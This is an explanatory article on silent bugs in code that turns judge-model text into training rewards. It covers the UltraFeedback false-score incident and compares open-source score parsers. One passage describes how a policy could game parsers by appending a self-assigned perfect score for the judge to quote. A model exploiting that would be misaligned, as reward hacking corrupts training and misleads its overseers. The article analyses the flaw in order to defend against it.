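# Score-parsing and scale-conversion bugs in AI feedback pipelines, and how to catch them

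## How a judge model's text becomes a training reward

AI feedback is the practice of training one language model on the verdicts of another. This training requires a very large number of judgements about which answers are good, and human judgements are slow to collect and cost money. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs roughly a dollar or more and one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore give much of the grading to a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's responses. The model being trained is called the *policy*.

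A judge model produces text, but training needs numbers, so ordinary code has to convert one into the other. The code finds the grade in the text, checks that it is a valid grade, converts it to the scale that training expects, and decides what to store when it finds no grade. A mistake in this code changes what the policy learns from the judge's text without changing the text itself. Usually no error message appears and the wrong scores look like any others, which is called *silent corruption*.

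### One grade, from prompt to record

Say a user asks for three causes of the First World War and the year it began, and the policy writes four different responses, A, B, C and D. The pipeline pastes the question and one response into a prompt template and sends the result to the judge. The template asks for a short assessment, the *rationale*, and then for an overall score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), much as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did in *UltraFeedback* when they had GPT-4 grade a quarter of a million responses. For response A, this invented judge writes:

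> The answer names 2 of the 3 causes the user asked for and dates the start of the war to 1915, a year late. The writing is clear. Overall Score: 4/10

A reader can tell that the grade here is 4, but the text contains five numbers, so the *parser*, the code that extracts the score, needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule is usually a *regex*, a text pattern such as the words "Overall Score", a colon, then digits. Models write scores in many forms, so one pattern is rarely enough. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries five patterns in order. It looks for a number in a LaTeX box, then in bold, then in double square brackets, then after a label like "score" or "rating". If all of those fail, it takes the last standalone integer that fits the scale. That last rule is a guess, but its result looks the same in the data as a clearly labeled score.

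The next step is a validity check. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in seven judge models, uses a strict one. It counts a reply as an extraction failure if the reply contains no integer, an integer outside 1 to 10, or several integers with nothing to single one out. The pipeline logs these failures and excludes them from the analysis. Less than 3% of each judge's replies failed, and over half of the failures gave the score in words or broke off before reaching it. A parser's *coverage* is the share of replies for which it returns any verdict, here above 97%. High coverage means that few scores are missing, but the extracted scores may still be wrong.

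The code then converts the 4 to the range and direction that training expects, a step called *scale mapping*. A common target is 0 to 1, with higher meaning better, so the code subtracts 1 and divides by 9, which gives response A 0.33. The arithmetic differs between pipelines. In *Translate-R1* (2026), which trains models to use translation tools, the judge for summaries writes something like "PASS,3" between tags. The code divides the 3 by 4, then multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks once the summary is more than twice as long as the reference. A summary three times the reference length would keep about 61% of its 0.75.

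Many pipelines also combine several scores for each response. A judge may grade accuracy and completeness separately, or apply a list of criteria written for that prompt (rubric rewards), and the code then averages or adds the scores. Response A has only one grade, so this step doesn't change it. Suppose the judge gives B an 8, C a 7 and D a 5.

### What training does with the grades

One option is *binarisation*, which discards most of the numerical information by reducing several scored responses to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) had four graded responses for each prompt, as in the example. They kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and drew one of the other three at random as rejected. In the example, B is chosen, and A, C or D is rejected.

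Pairs like these can train a *reward model*, a model that predicts a numeric reward for a response. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends on their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a win probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 0.88. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs of chosen $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$. The trained reward model then grades new responses while the policy trains, so a systematic error in the pairs can spread to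 responses that the judge never graded.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy's own probabilities can play the part of the reward. Each response has an implicit reward

$$h = \beta \log \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the policy gives the response, $q$ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from the copy. The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(h_c - h_r)$, with $h_c$ for the chosen response and $h_r$ for the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. That is sensible if the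 labels are right, and it has an unpleasant consequence if they are not. Take a pair that the policy already ranks correctly, with a lead of 2 on this implicit reward. With correct labels the update has a weight of 0.12. If a bug has swapped chosen and rejected, the weight is 0.88, so the swapped pair pulls about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each gets a reward $r_i$, and training uses the *advantage*, the reward minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

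$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For grades of 4, 8, 7 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages are −1.26 for A, 1.26 for B, 0.63 for C and −0.63 for D. The rescaled rewards between 0 and 1 give the same four advantages, because adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, does not change the result.

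### Four ways to get it wrong

The bugs in this code fall into four kinds. The table gives the GRPO advantages that each kind produces for the same four responses.

| What the code does | A (grade 4) | B (grade 8) | C (grade 7) | D (grade 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and converts correctly | −1.26 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 |
| Extracts the wrong number: A's "4/10" becomes 10 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
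| Uses the wrong scale: cuts grades off at 5 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Fills in a default: A gets 0.5 | −0.73 | 1.36 | 0.52 | −1.15 |
| Reverses the direction | 1.26 | −1.26 | −0.63 | 0.63 |

A parser that takes the last integer between 1 and 10 misreads the judge's text on A. It skips 1915 as out of range and returns the 10 from "4/10", which gives the worst response the top grade. Because GRPO compares responses within a group, the error also affects those the parser read correctly. B loses most of its advantage, and training now discourages C, a good answer. Under the *Zephyr* recipe, A would become the chosen response, and B, the best of the four, would have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. An error in UltraFeedback had the same effect, recording some of the lowest scores as the highest.

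A correctly read grade can also be converted using the wrong scale. Suppose a developer copies the conversion code from a project with grades from 1 to 5, and the code clips grades, moving any out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one. With the wrong range in the settings, 8, 7 and 5 all become 5, and the mediocre D gets the same reward as B. Clipping is normally a precaution. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), for example, clips grades to the valid range before converting them to 0–1.

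The effect of a scale error depends on the steps that follow it. If the code had only divided every grade by 5 instead of 10, GRPO would have cancelled the error when it divided by the standard deviation, and binarisation would have been unaffected because it uses only the order of the grades. The error does affect Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation. It also affects the reward-model loss that Meta used for Llama 2, which, as Lambert describes, subtracts a margin based on the gap between the two grades. Code that adds the grade to another reward on a different scale is affected too.

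Suppose the judge's reply on A breaks off after "The writing is clear." The reply contains no score, so the code records a *fallback default*, a preset value that replaces the missing score. Practice varies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which tests models rather than training them, labels an unreadable verdict "unknown" and scores it 0.0, the same as a failure. An NVIDIA tutorial for its reinforcement learning toolkit NeMo Gym uses 0.5. *SLMJury* records no number, excludes the case and keeps a count of such cases.

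A default of 0.5 would rank A above D, whose real grade maps to 0.44. A default of 0 would penalise the policy for the judge's unfinished reply, and in the stored data it would look the same as a real grade of 1, which also maps to 0. Excluding the case from training and keeping a count of such exclusions seems the safest of these choices where the training method allows it.

The last kind of bug reverses the direction of the scale. This can happen when one person writes a template in which 1 is the best mark and another writes code that treats higher scores as better, or when the code sorts the grades in ascending order and takes the first as chosen. Every advantage in the table changes sign, and the policy learns to write more answers like A. The bug doesn't affect extraction, coverage or the range of the scores.

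### Why the program keeps running

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines crash bugs as those with obvious symptoms, such as an exception or a program that hangs, and silent bugs as those that produce incorrect behaviour without raising an error. All four bugs above are silent because every wrong value in the example is a legal number in a place where the code expects a number. Nothing later in the pipeline has access to the correct value. According to *DeepSeekMath*, training methods in general "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function". The curve of average reward is little help in detecting these bugs, since it can climb steadily while the policy gets better at earning the wrong reward.

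Developers sometimes hide parsing failures deliberately, by adding defaults so that one unreadable reply does not crash a long run. This is reasonable as long as somebody counts how often the defaults are used. OpenAI's grading service for fine-tuning, which the company is now deprecating, returns a reward along with a separate true-or-false flag for a judge reply it could not parse, but the flag is useful only if the developer's code checks it.

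A parser that never finds a score can go unnoticed in GRPO. If it always records 0, every response in a group has the same reward and the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, gives a version of the formula with a small constant in the denominator. The advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Groups with identical rewards are common even when the grading is correct, so a few of them would not arouse suspicion, but a run in which every group has identical rewards should.

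Tools that test the neural network itself don't test the code that parses a judge's scores. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents such a tool for PyTorch, reviews two collections of real bugs. In one, 9 of 28 bugs were silent, and no test of the model could have caught 6 of those 9. In the other, the same was true of 15 of 18 silent bugs. The samples are small and none of the listed examples is a score parser, but most of the silent bugs were in the code around the model, such as the training loop and the data pipeline, and score-parsing code is also part of that surrounding code.

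### Misreading the judge and misjudging the response

Judge models also make many mistakes of their own. They are inconsistent and tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models, as Lambert notes. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Even if a parser correctly converts such an approval into a reward of 1, the reward is wrong because the verdict is wrong.

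A parsing bug records a different score from the one the judge gave, such as a 10 when the judge wrote 4. This is a separate problem from whether 4 was a fair grade. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction in their map of where errors enter training, which puts answer extraction and configuration at one point and the checker or judge at another. They cite a finding that extraction alone can shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

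Parsing errors are easier to find and fix than errors in the judge's opinion. Showing that a parser misread a score only requires comparing the judge's text with the stored number. Someone who knows nothing about the First World War can see that "Overall Score: 4/10" does not mean 10. Showing that the judge was wrong requires a better opinion of the response, from an expert or a reference answer, and even experts may disagree on an open-ended question. A parsing error is also easier to repair, because a corrected parser can run over the saved replies without calling the judge again.

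This only works if the pipeline saves the judge's replies along with the parsed scores. If it saves only the scores, you can't tell a 10 caused by a parser bug from a 10 given by a lenient judge.

Some cases are borderline. If the template never states which end of the scale is best, the judge may grade in one direction while the code interprets scores in the other. The fault is then in the instructions that connect them. A judge can also contradict itself by praising a response at length and then writing "Overall Score: 2". A parser that records 2 has read the text correctly, so by the definition here this is a judging error, even though the stored score looks just like one produced by a reversed scale.

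## UltraFeedback: lowest scores recorded as the highest

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, were browsing UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of responses graded by GPT-4. They found responses with a perfect 10 beside rationales in which GPT-4 called them failures. The dataset had recorded some of the lowest grades as the highest. By then, the H4 team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had released Zephyr, a chat model trained on the same data. Zephyr had just set a record on chat benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters, so its results gave no reason to suspect a bug.

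### Two sets of grades for the same responses

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback from 63,967 prompts in six existing datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models such as Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They collected one response from each model drawn, for a total of 255,864. GPT-4 then graded every response in two ways.

For the first set of grades, GPT-4 saw a prompt together with all four responses and rated each response from 1 to 5 on one aspect at a time, with a short explanation. The four aspects were instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For the second set, GPT-4 saw one response on its own. Its instructions were to act as a teacher, give specific and constructive feedback, and finish with an overall score from 1 to 10. The feedback, which UltraFeedback calls a critique, serves as the rationale for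 the overall score, and the dataset stores the two together.

The bug affected the overall scores, but accounts differ on whether Zephyr used them. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the response with the "highest mean score", which sounds like an average of the aspect ratings, while Argilla reported that Zephyr had used the overall score. Argilla's version seems more likely, because its staff saw the mismatch between scores and quality in Zephyr's own training file, and an average of ratings from 1 to 5 can never be 10. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a later paper that used the binarised data, also describes the chosen response as the one with the highest overall score.

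### A 10 beside a scathing rationale

Argilla's staff found the bug while building distilabel, a tool for producing AI feedback. They wanted to understand the data that others had trained on, so they loaded UltraFeedback into their annotation software and sorted the chosen responses by score, highest first. Many of the top responses were poor, though they should have been among the best in the dataset. The staff then added GPT-4's rationales to the display and found that these matched their own judgment of the responses rather than the scores. In most of the mismatched cases, the score was exactly 10, according to *notus-7b-v1*, the model card for a model Argilla trained soon afterwards.

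For one of these responses, the model was supposed to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo, asking for the customer's details and then starting a chat. According to the rationale, the response contained no output, but its recorded score was 10.

dvsrepo (2023) described the problem to the team on November 27 in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, a public GitHub thread. Responses with the lowest score, "1 or less", had ended up with a high one, "10 or 8.0 or 7.5 who knows!" dvsrepo had already gone through a few hundred responses with a 10 and found most of them "totally useless", judging by the rationale. Argilla also reported the bug to OpenBMB, the group that publishes UltraFeedback, and told the H4 team.

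Neither the thread nor Argilla's later accounts give the cause. As one repair, dvsrepo proposed dividing the false scores by ten. That fits the reported values, since 1, 0.8 and 0.75 become 10, 8 and 7.5 when multiplied by ten, but nobody in the thread points to code that does the multiplying. It is therefore unclear whether a parser misread GPT-4's text or a scale mapping wrongly converted a correctly read number. A range check on the stored scores would have missed the error in either case, because 10, 8 and 7.5 are all valid grades on a scale from 1 to 10.

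Argilla's staff apparently couldn't settle individual cases by rereading the line in which GPT-4 gave its score. The rationales quoted in the thread stop before that line, so the only score left was the false one. The staff had to work out from the prose what score GPT-4 had probably given.

### Searching the rationales by tone

There were 64,000 rationales, too many to read by hand, so dvsrepo proposed using sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is, to find high scores with negative rationales. The search would cover only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, the one that binarisation picks. dvsrepo suggested TextBlob, a simple program whose main advantage was speed, on the theory that GPT-4 criticised really bad responses bluntly enough for a crude tool to detect.

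Two days later another contributor, plaguss, instead posted results from a small classifier, a version of the language model DistilBERT trained to label text as positive or negative. It returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. To put the results on a single scale, plaguss kept the confidence for positive labels and subtracted it from 1 for negative ones, so 0 means confidently negative and 1 means confidently positive.

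About 1,800 responses (just under 3% of all the prompts) had a score of 10 and a sentiment below 0.3, and plaguss thought most of them needed a new score. Scores from 8 up to but not including 10 looked more reliable. Even where the sentiment was below 0.001, the answers were imperfect but "mostly ok". A harsh rationale by itself is therefore weak evidence that a score is wrong. GPT-4 was instructed to describe weaknesses and suggest improvements, and it could do that at length for an answer it rated 8.

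plaguss also calculated the correlation between score and sentiment, first for nearly the whole dataset and then for smaller and smaller groups of high-scoring responses.

| Lowest score included | Prompts | Correlation between score and sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62,670 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 61,895 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 58,044 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 42,703 | −0.05 |
| 9 | 9,964 | −0.60 |

In the first row, higher scores go with kinder rationales, as they should. The correlation of −0.60 further down means that the highest scores in that group tend to have the harshest rationales. Some weakening is normal when a group's scores are nearly the same, because the differences between them are mostly noise, but that noise would move the correlation towards zero, not to −0.60.

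A few bad cases are enough to turn the correlation negative. In a hypothetical set of ten responses, eight score 9 and two score 10. Six of the 9s have positive rationales and two have negative ones, while both 10s have negative rationales. If positive counts as 1 and negative as 0, the correlation between score and rationale is −0.61. The real proportions were similar, with the 1,800 flagged cases making up about 18% of the 9,964 prompts whose best score was 9 or more. These cases were too few to turn the correlation negative across all of UltraFeedback, so someone who calculated only that correlation would have got a positive number and might well have looked no further.

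The classifier also made some bad mistakes. It labelled the rationale in the Wells Fargo case positive with a confidence of 0.99, although the rationale contains the words "you provided no output". Much of the rest is friendly advice, including a reminder that it's fine to admit to being unsure. dvsrepo had noticed that the response had a 10 and a very high sentiment even though its rationale was not especially positive, and suspected the conversion formula for negative labels, but the formula was not the cause. Another rationale, which had fewer kind words, got a sentiment of 0.0002. It criticised a response for offering help with other queries when the task was to turn a scientific fact into a question. plaguss acknowledged that the classifier had been wrong about many other rationales.

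Sentiment analysis measures tone, and the tone of these rationales came partly from GPT-4 playing the role of a teacher. What matters is the grade the text implies, so it would be better to have a language model read each rationale and infer that grade.

The figure of 1,800 is therefore rough. It includes some responses that deserved their score and omits failures with politely worded rationales. It also omits every false 8.0 and 7.5, because the filter selected only 10s. Those would be harder to find anyway. By plaguss's counts, about half of all prompts had a best score of at least 8 but below 9, so a false 8 is one among many genuine ones. A few days later, Argilla put the number of problem cases at about 2,000.

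### How picking the best of four multiplies the error

The false 10s were a much smaller share of the responses than of the training pairs. If each flagged prompt had one false 10, 1,800 of the 255,864 responses were wrong, or 0.7%. Zephyr's recipe kept one chosen response per prompt, so the same 1,800 errors made up 2.8% of the chosen responses.

This follows from choosing by the highest score. Call the share of responses with a false 10 $p$. A false 10 can tie with another 10, but it can't lose to anything. Ignoring ties, the chosen response is a false one whenever at least one of the four has a false 10. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

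$$1-(1-p)^4 \approx 4p \quad \text{for small } p.$$

Errors may not be independent in practice. Several models can easily fail on the same difficult prompt, and two false 10s on one prompt still produce only one bad chosen response. Such overlap brings the share of prompts with a bad chosen response below $4p$, which is the maximum. False scores of 7.5 are less dangerous because they have to beat the scores of the other three responses. The best score was 8 or more in about two thirds of prompts, so a false 7.5 would usually have lost.

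Errors that lower a score do less damage to the chosen side. If a bug records an excellent response as a 1, the runner-up is chosen instead, and it is often nearly as good. The misgraded response can still do some harm as the rejected half of the pair, but the recipe draws that half at random, so this happens only a third of the time. Picking the maximum therefore favors upward errors, and the problem grows with the number of candidates. With the same 0.7% error rate and sixteen responses per prompt, about 11% of the chosen responses would be chosen in error.

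According to dvsrepo, the responses with false 10s in UltraFeedback had originally received the lowest grades in the dataset. Almost any response drawn as the rejected one would therefore have been better, making the pair reversed. In the DPO case worked out earlier, where the policy already prefers the better response in every pair by a lead of 2, each reversed pair has about seven times the weight of a correct pair in the updates. The 2.8% of pairs that are reversed would then carry more than a sixth of the total weight. For the Wells Fargo prompt, training would have made a reply with no output more likely.

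### Notus against Zephyr

Argilla made its own binarised version of the dataset rather than wait for a repaired one. It ignored the overall scores and chose the response with the highest average of the four aspect ratings. It then trained a model, Notus, from the same starting model as Zephyr and with the same DPO recipe, so that only the preference data differed. Argilla announced Notus on December 1, four days after the thread opened.

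| Benchmark | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| ARC | 62.03 | 64.59 |
| HellaSwag | 84.36 | 84.78 |
| MMLU | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Winogrande | 77.74 | 79.40 |
| GSM8K | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| DROP | 9.66 | 8.91 |

The first two benchmarks test chat. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the answers in short two-turn conversations. The other seven are academic tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

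Notus leads Zephyr on AlpacaEval by 0.82 points, or about seven questions. Tunstall and colleagues give an error of 1.03 points for Zephyr's result alone, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, Notus is slightly behind. It does better on five of the seven academic tests, by roughly 2 to 2.6 points on ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, which is the best evidence that the new data helped. It does worse on TruthfulQA, but UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test, so both models had trained on some of its material and the comparison is of little use. Argilla learned of this from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and added a warning to the model card.

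dvsrepo had written that avoiding the overall score produced "a better model". Perhaps it did, but with one model per dataset it's hard to separate a small improvement from luck in training.

Even a clear win for Notus wouldn't have shown how much damage the bug did. According to Argilla, about 50% of the chosen responses changed in the new dataset, but the search had flagged only about 3% of prompts. Most of the changes came from choosing responses by their aspect ratings instead of their overall scores. GPT-4 had produced the two in separate calls, with different instructions and scales, and had seen one response at a time for the overall scores but all four together for the aspect ratings. Ties probably added to the difference, since two responses can easily both get an 8 overall, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

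Fifty percent is still surprisingly high. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, the chosen response would change in 75% of cases, since there are four to pick from. GPT-4's two sets of grades came closer to that rate than one would like. This disagreement is a weakness of the judge, and fixing the false 10s would have left nearly all of it in place.

Isolating the bug's effect would require keeping the overall scores, correcting only the false ones, and training again, and none of these comparisons does exactly that. Argilla did ask in the model card whether overall scores or aspect ratings would work better once the data was clean. About half a year later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used a version of UltraFeedback that Argilla had since released, which they describe as manually cleaned and without the TruthfulQA prompts. They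 trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model once on 60,908 pairs chosen by overall score and once on the same number chosen by averaged aspect ratings.

The starting model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks. Training on the overall scores raised this to 60.3, and training on the averaged ratings raised it to 61.0. The averaged ratings did better on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, by about 2 points each, and slightly worse on the other three categories. If averaged ratings have a small advantage even on cleaned data, some or all of Notus's small lead over Zephyr may have come from the averaging and not from removing the bug. This is only suggestive, because the models and benchmarks differ and the comparison depends on how thorough the cleaning was.

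Cui and colleagues had made a similar comparison with reward models. The model trained with aspect ratings agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the one trained with overall scores. Most of the gap came from one test set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. They suggest that aspect ratings are more precise, and that seeing all four responses together keeps GPT-4's standards consistent. If they used the uncorrected overall scores, the bug is a third possible explanation. This explanation is slightly more plausible because they trained with Llama 2's margin loss, which treats a false 10 against a genuine 3 as a very clear preference.

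Any such effect was probably small. The aspect-rating version of the training data had more than five of the six possible pairs per UltraFeedback prompt, so it must have used nearly every pairing of the four responses. One false 10 then affects three of the six pairs, which makes the share of bad pairs about $2p$, or 1.4%, instead of $4p$. UltraFeedback supplied less than half of the pairs in the full training mixture, so well under 1% of all the pairs would have involved a false 10.

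The bug barely affected chat benchmark scores, so anyone who relied on them would have had no reason to look for it. But the false 10s were obvious to a person who sorted the data and read what GPT-4 had written.

### What became of the repair

The plan in the thread was to find the false scores, lower them, and publish a clean dataset so that others would stop building on the faulty one. The thread ends on November 29 with the table of correlations, before anyone had changed a score. Argilla wrote in the Notus model card that the repair was still under way and that the switch to averaged ratings was a temporary workaround. The H4 team ran its own experiment to check the new binarisation method. The manually cleaned version was available by mid-2024, when Ivison and colleagues used it.

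Zephyr's method of choosing pairs is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained on 61,100 pairs from what it describes as the version used for Zephyr, with the highest-scored response as chosen. *Helpful or Safe*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a binarised version of UltraFeedback as widely used for DPO-style training. A description such as "highest-scored response as chosen" fits both a faulty copy and a repaired one, so readers can't tell from it which copy a model was trained on.

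Removing the false 10s also wouldn't correct any errors in the remaining pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher in a fair number of UltraFeedback's pairs, and such disagreements can come from GPT-4's judgement as easily as from a bug. The false 10s are much easier to check for, because anyone can sort the dataset by overall score and read the first few dozen rationales.

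## Reading a number out of text: open-source parsers compared

It is still unclear which code put the false 10s into UltraFeedback, but several open-source tools contain parsers that do a similar job. Most are only a few lines long, so a reader can work out what they do with a given reply. Some misread scores, and others miss scores that a person would see.

### Five parsers, line by line

Argilla's distilabel had its own parser for the aspect-rating prompt from Cui and colleagues. For each response, the judge should write a heading ("#### Output for Text 1"), a line such as "Rating: 4" and a line that begins with "Rationale:". In version 0.2.0, the parser cuts the reply at the headings and keeps the two lines after each one. It then splits both lines at every colon followed by a space, and takes the second piece:

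```
rating = float(rating.split(": ")[1])
rationale = rationale.split(": ")[1]
```

Python's `float` converts "4" or "4.5" to a number but raises an error on "4/5" or "4 out of 5". This parser therefore rarely misreads a score, but it accepts almost no variation in format. If the judge leaves out the headings, the parser has nothing to loop over and returns an empty list without raising an error.

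Argilla rewrote the parser for version 1.0.0. The new code, in *Preference tasks*, takes the first whole number between "Rating:" and the rationale and treats "N/A" and "None" as missing scores.

Another distilabel parser handles UltraCM, a judge model from the UltraFeedback project. The prompt ends with "Overall Score: ", so the reply should begin with a number, and the code in Argilla's *ultracm* accepts a number only at the start. Versions 0.2.0 and 0.5.0 use the same pattern.

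LLMJudge is part of OpenEnv, a framework for building environments in which language models train. By default, it takes the first number in the judge's reply, though developers can supply another pattern. One example prompt in the code ends with "Score (0-1):". If the judge repeats that label and replies "Score (0-1): 0.8", the parser returns 0, the bottom of the scale. The example in OpenEnv's current tutorial, *Rubrics*, which also appears in the version 0.4.1 documentation, still takes the first number and relies on telling the judge to "Reply with the number only".

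MT-Bench's judge prompt requires the score in double square brackets, as in "7". The benchmark's 2023 code searches for that format, then for a number in single brackets, and records −1 if it finds neither. The second search can return a citation in the rationale, such as "[3]", as the score. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, keeps the double brackets in a grading prompt called *SCORING_TEMPLATE*.

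### The same six replies through each parser

The table shows what each parser extracts from six invented replies, each written in the form the parser's prompt asks for. For the two UltraFeedback parsers, the label is "Rating:" and a rationale line follows. For UltraCM, the reply omits any opening label because the prompt already contains it. For MT-Bench, the label is dropped and the whole grade goes in double brackets, so the first reply becomes "8/10". The last column shows the result of taking the last number in the text, a rule NVIDIA uses in its numeric_match function. Misreadings are in bold, and "none" means the parser found no score.

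| Judge's reply | Correct | UltraFeedback 0.2.0 | UltraFeedback 1.0.0 | UltraCM | LLMJudge | MT-Bench | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `8/10` | 8 | error | 8 | 8 | 8 | none | **10** |
| `Score: 7.5 out of 10` | 7.5 | error | **7** | 7.5 | 7.5 | none | **10** |
| `Meets 3 of 4 criteria. Score: 6` | 6 | 6 | 6 | none | **3** | 6 | 6 |
| `N/A` | none | error | none | none | none | none | none |
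| `Score: **8**` | 8 | error | 8 | none | 8 | none | 8 |
| `The answer ends with "Score: 10". Score: 2` | 2 | error | **10** | none | **10** | **10** | 2 |

The LLMJudge column shows each number before clamping. By default, the code clamps scores to the range 0 to 1, which would turn all five numbers into 1. MT-Bench's parser would do much better if the judge put only the number in brackets, because it could then read the 8, the 7.5 and the bold 8.

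A parser that takes the first number in a reply fails when the rationale contains a number before the score, and one that takes the last number fails on grades like "8/10", where it returns 10. Neither rule is safe when the judge writes freely, and switching from one to the other only changes which replies are parsed incorrectly.

The last reply is the most worrying for training. The judge quotes a self-assigned score from the response, in the same format as the judge's own, and three of the parsers record the quoted 10 instead of the judge's 2. A policy could learn to exploit this by ending its answers with a perfect score, since it would be rewarded whenever the judge quoted that score.

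MT-Bench's code for comparing two answers has a related weakness. It checks whether "A" occurs anywhere in the reply, and looks for "B" only if "A" is absent. If a judge writes "I first leaned towards A, but my verdict is B", the code records a vote for A.

A parser can reduce the errors in the table by looking for a label and taking the last labelled number. A pattern that requires "Score:", allows asterisks, and then reads a number would get 7.5, 6, 8 and 2 right. It would miss the bare "8/10" but misread nothing. It would still fail if the judge quoted the response's score after giving its own, so the prompt should ask for the score on the last line, and the parser should check that nothing follows it.

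Argilla's *prometheus*, a parser for another judge model, is stricter. It expects the rationale, a full stop, the marker "[RESULT]" and a whole number, in that order. According to a comment in the code, a regex is safer than splitting on the marker because the rationale may contain the marker too. That's true if the rationale only mentions the marker, but if it quotes the marker between a full stop and a number, the parser takes the quoted number. The parser also finds nothing if the rationale spans multiple lines, because the dot in a Python regex does not match a line break by default.

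### How the parser cuts the rationale short

The line of code that extracts the rationale in distilabel 0.2.0 has a bug of its own. It keeps only the text between the first colon and the next one. Suppose the judge writes:

> Rationale: Clear, polite and well organised. One problem: it answers a different question.

The stored rationale is "Clear, polite and well organised. One problem". The score is unaffected and no error appears, but the explanation for a low score is lost. Judges often put a colon just before their most important point, as in "The main flaw is this: ...". The parser also reads only one line of rationale per response, so it drops any later paragraphs.

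This would have weakened the kind of search dvsrepo and plaguss ran on UltraFeedback, which used the tone of rationales to find wrong scores. A sentiment classifier would probably classify the shortened rationale above as positive, so a false 10 would appear to match it.

UltraCM's parser loses text in another way. After reading the score, it takes the rest of the line as the critique, or the next line if the score stands alone. If the judge writes "8/10" and starts its critique on a new line, the code stores 8 as the score and "/10" as the critique.

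The 1.0.0 version keeps the colons but splits the whole reply at blank lines, which is worse if a rationale has two paragraphs. The second paragraph has no rating, so the code adds an empty rating to the list. If four responses have ratings of 5, 2, 4 and 3, and the first rationale has two paragraphs, the list becomes 5, empty, 2, 4, 3. If later code matches ratings to responses by position without checking the list's length, the second response has no rating, and the third and fourth get valid ratings that the judge gave to other responses: the second's 2 and the third's 4.

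Later checks should therefore use the judge's complete reply, not the extracted rationale.

### Misreading or failing to read

A strict pattern misses some scores, while a loose one misreads some. Missed scores are usually the lesser problem because code can count them, but they do real harm if the code treats them as bad scores.

NeMo-Skills, an NVIDIA toolkit for evaluating and training models, read a judge's verdict by looking for the exact text "Judgement:" followed by yes or no. The judge, GPT-4o, sometimes put the word "Judgement" in bold, which placed asterisks before the colon, and the toolkit then counted a "yes" as a "no". *Introduce regex for small differences of formatting from judge* (wprazuch, 2025) loosened the pattern to allow up to two asterisks on each side of the word, spaces before the colon, and any capitalization. This considerably changed the results on HLE, a benchmark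 of very hard questions.

| HLE questions | Judged correct before | Judged correct after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.70% | 10.24% |
| Math | 8.91% | 16.39% |
| Engineering | 3.13% | 6.25% |
| Chemistry | 4.95% | 7.92% |

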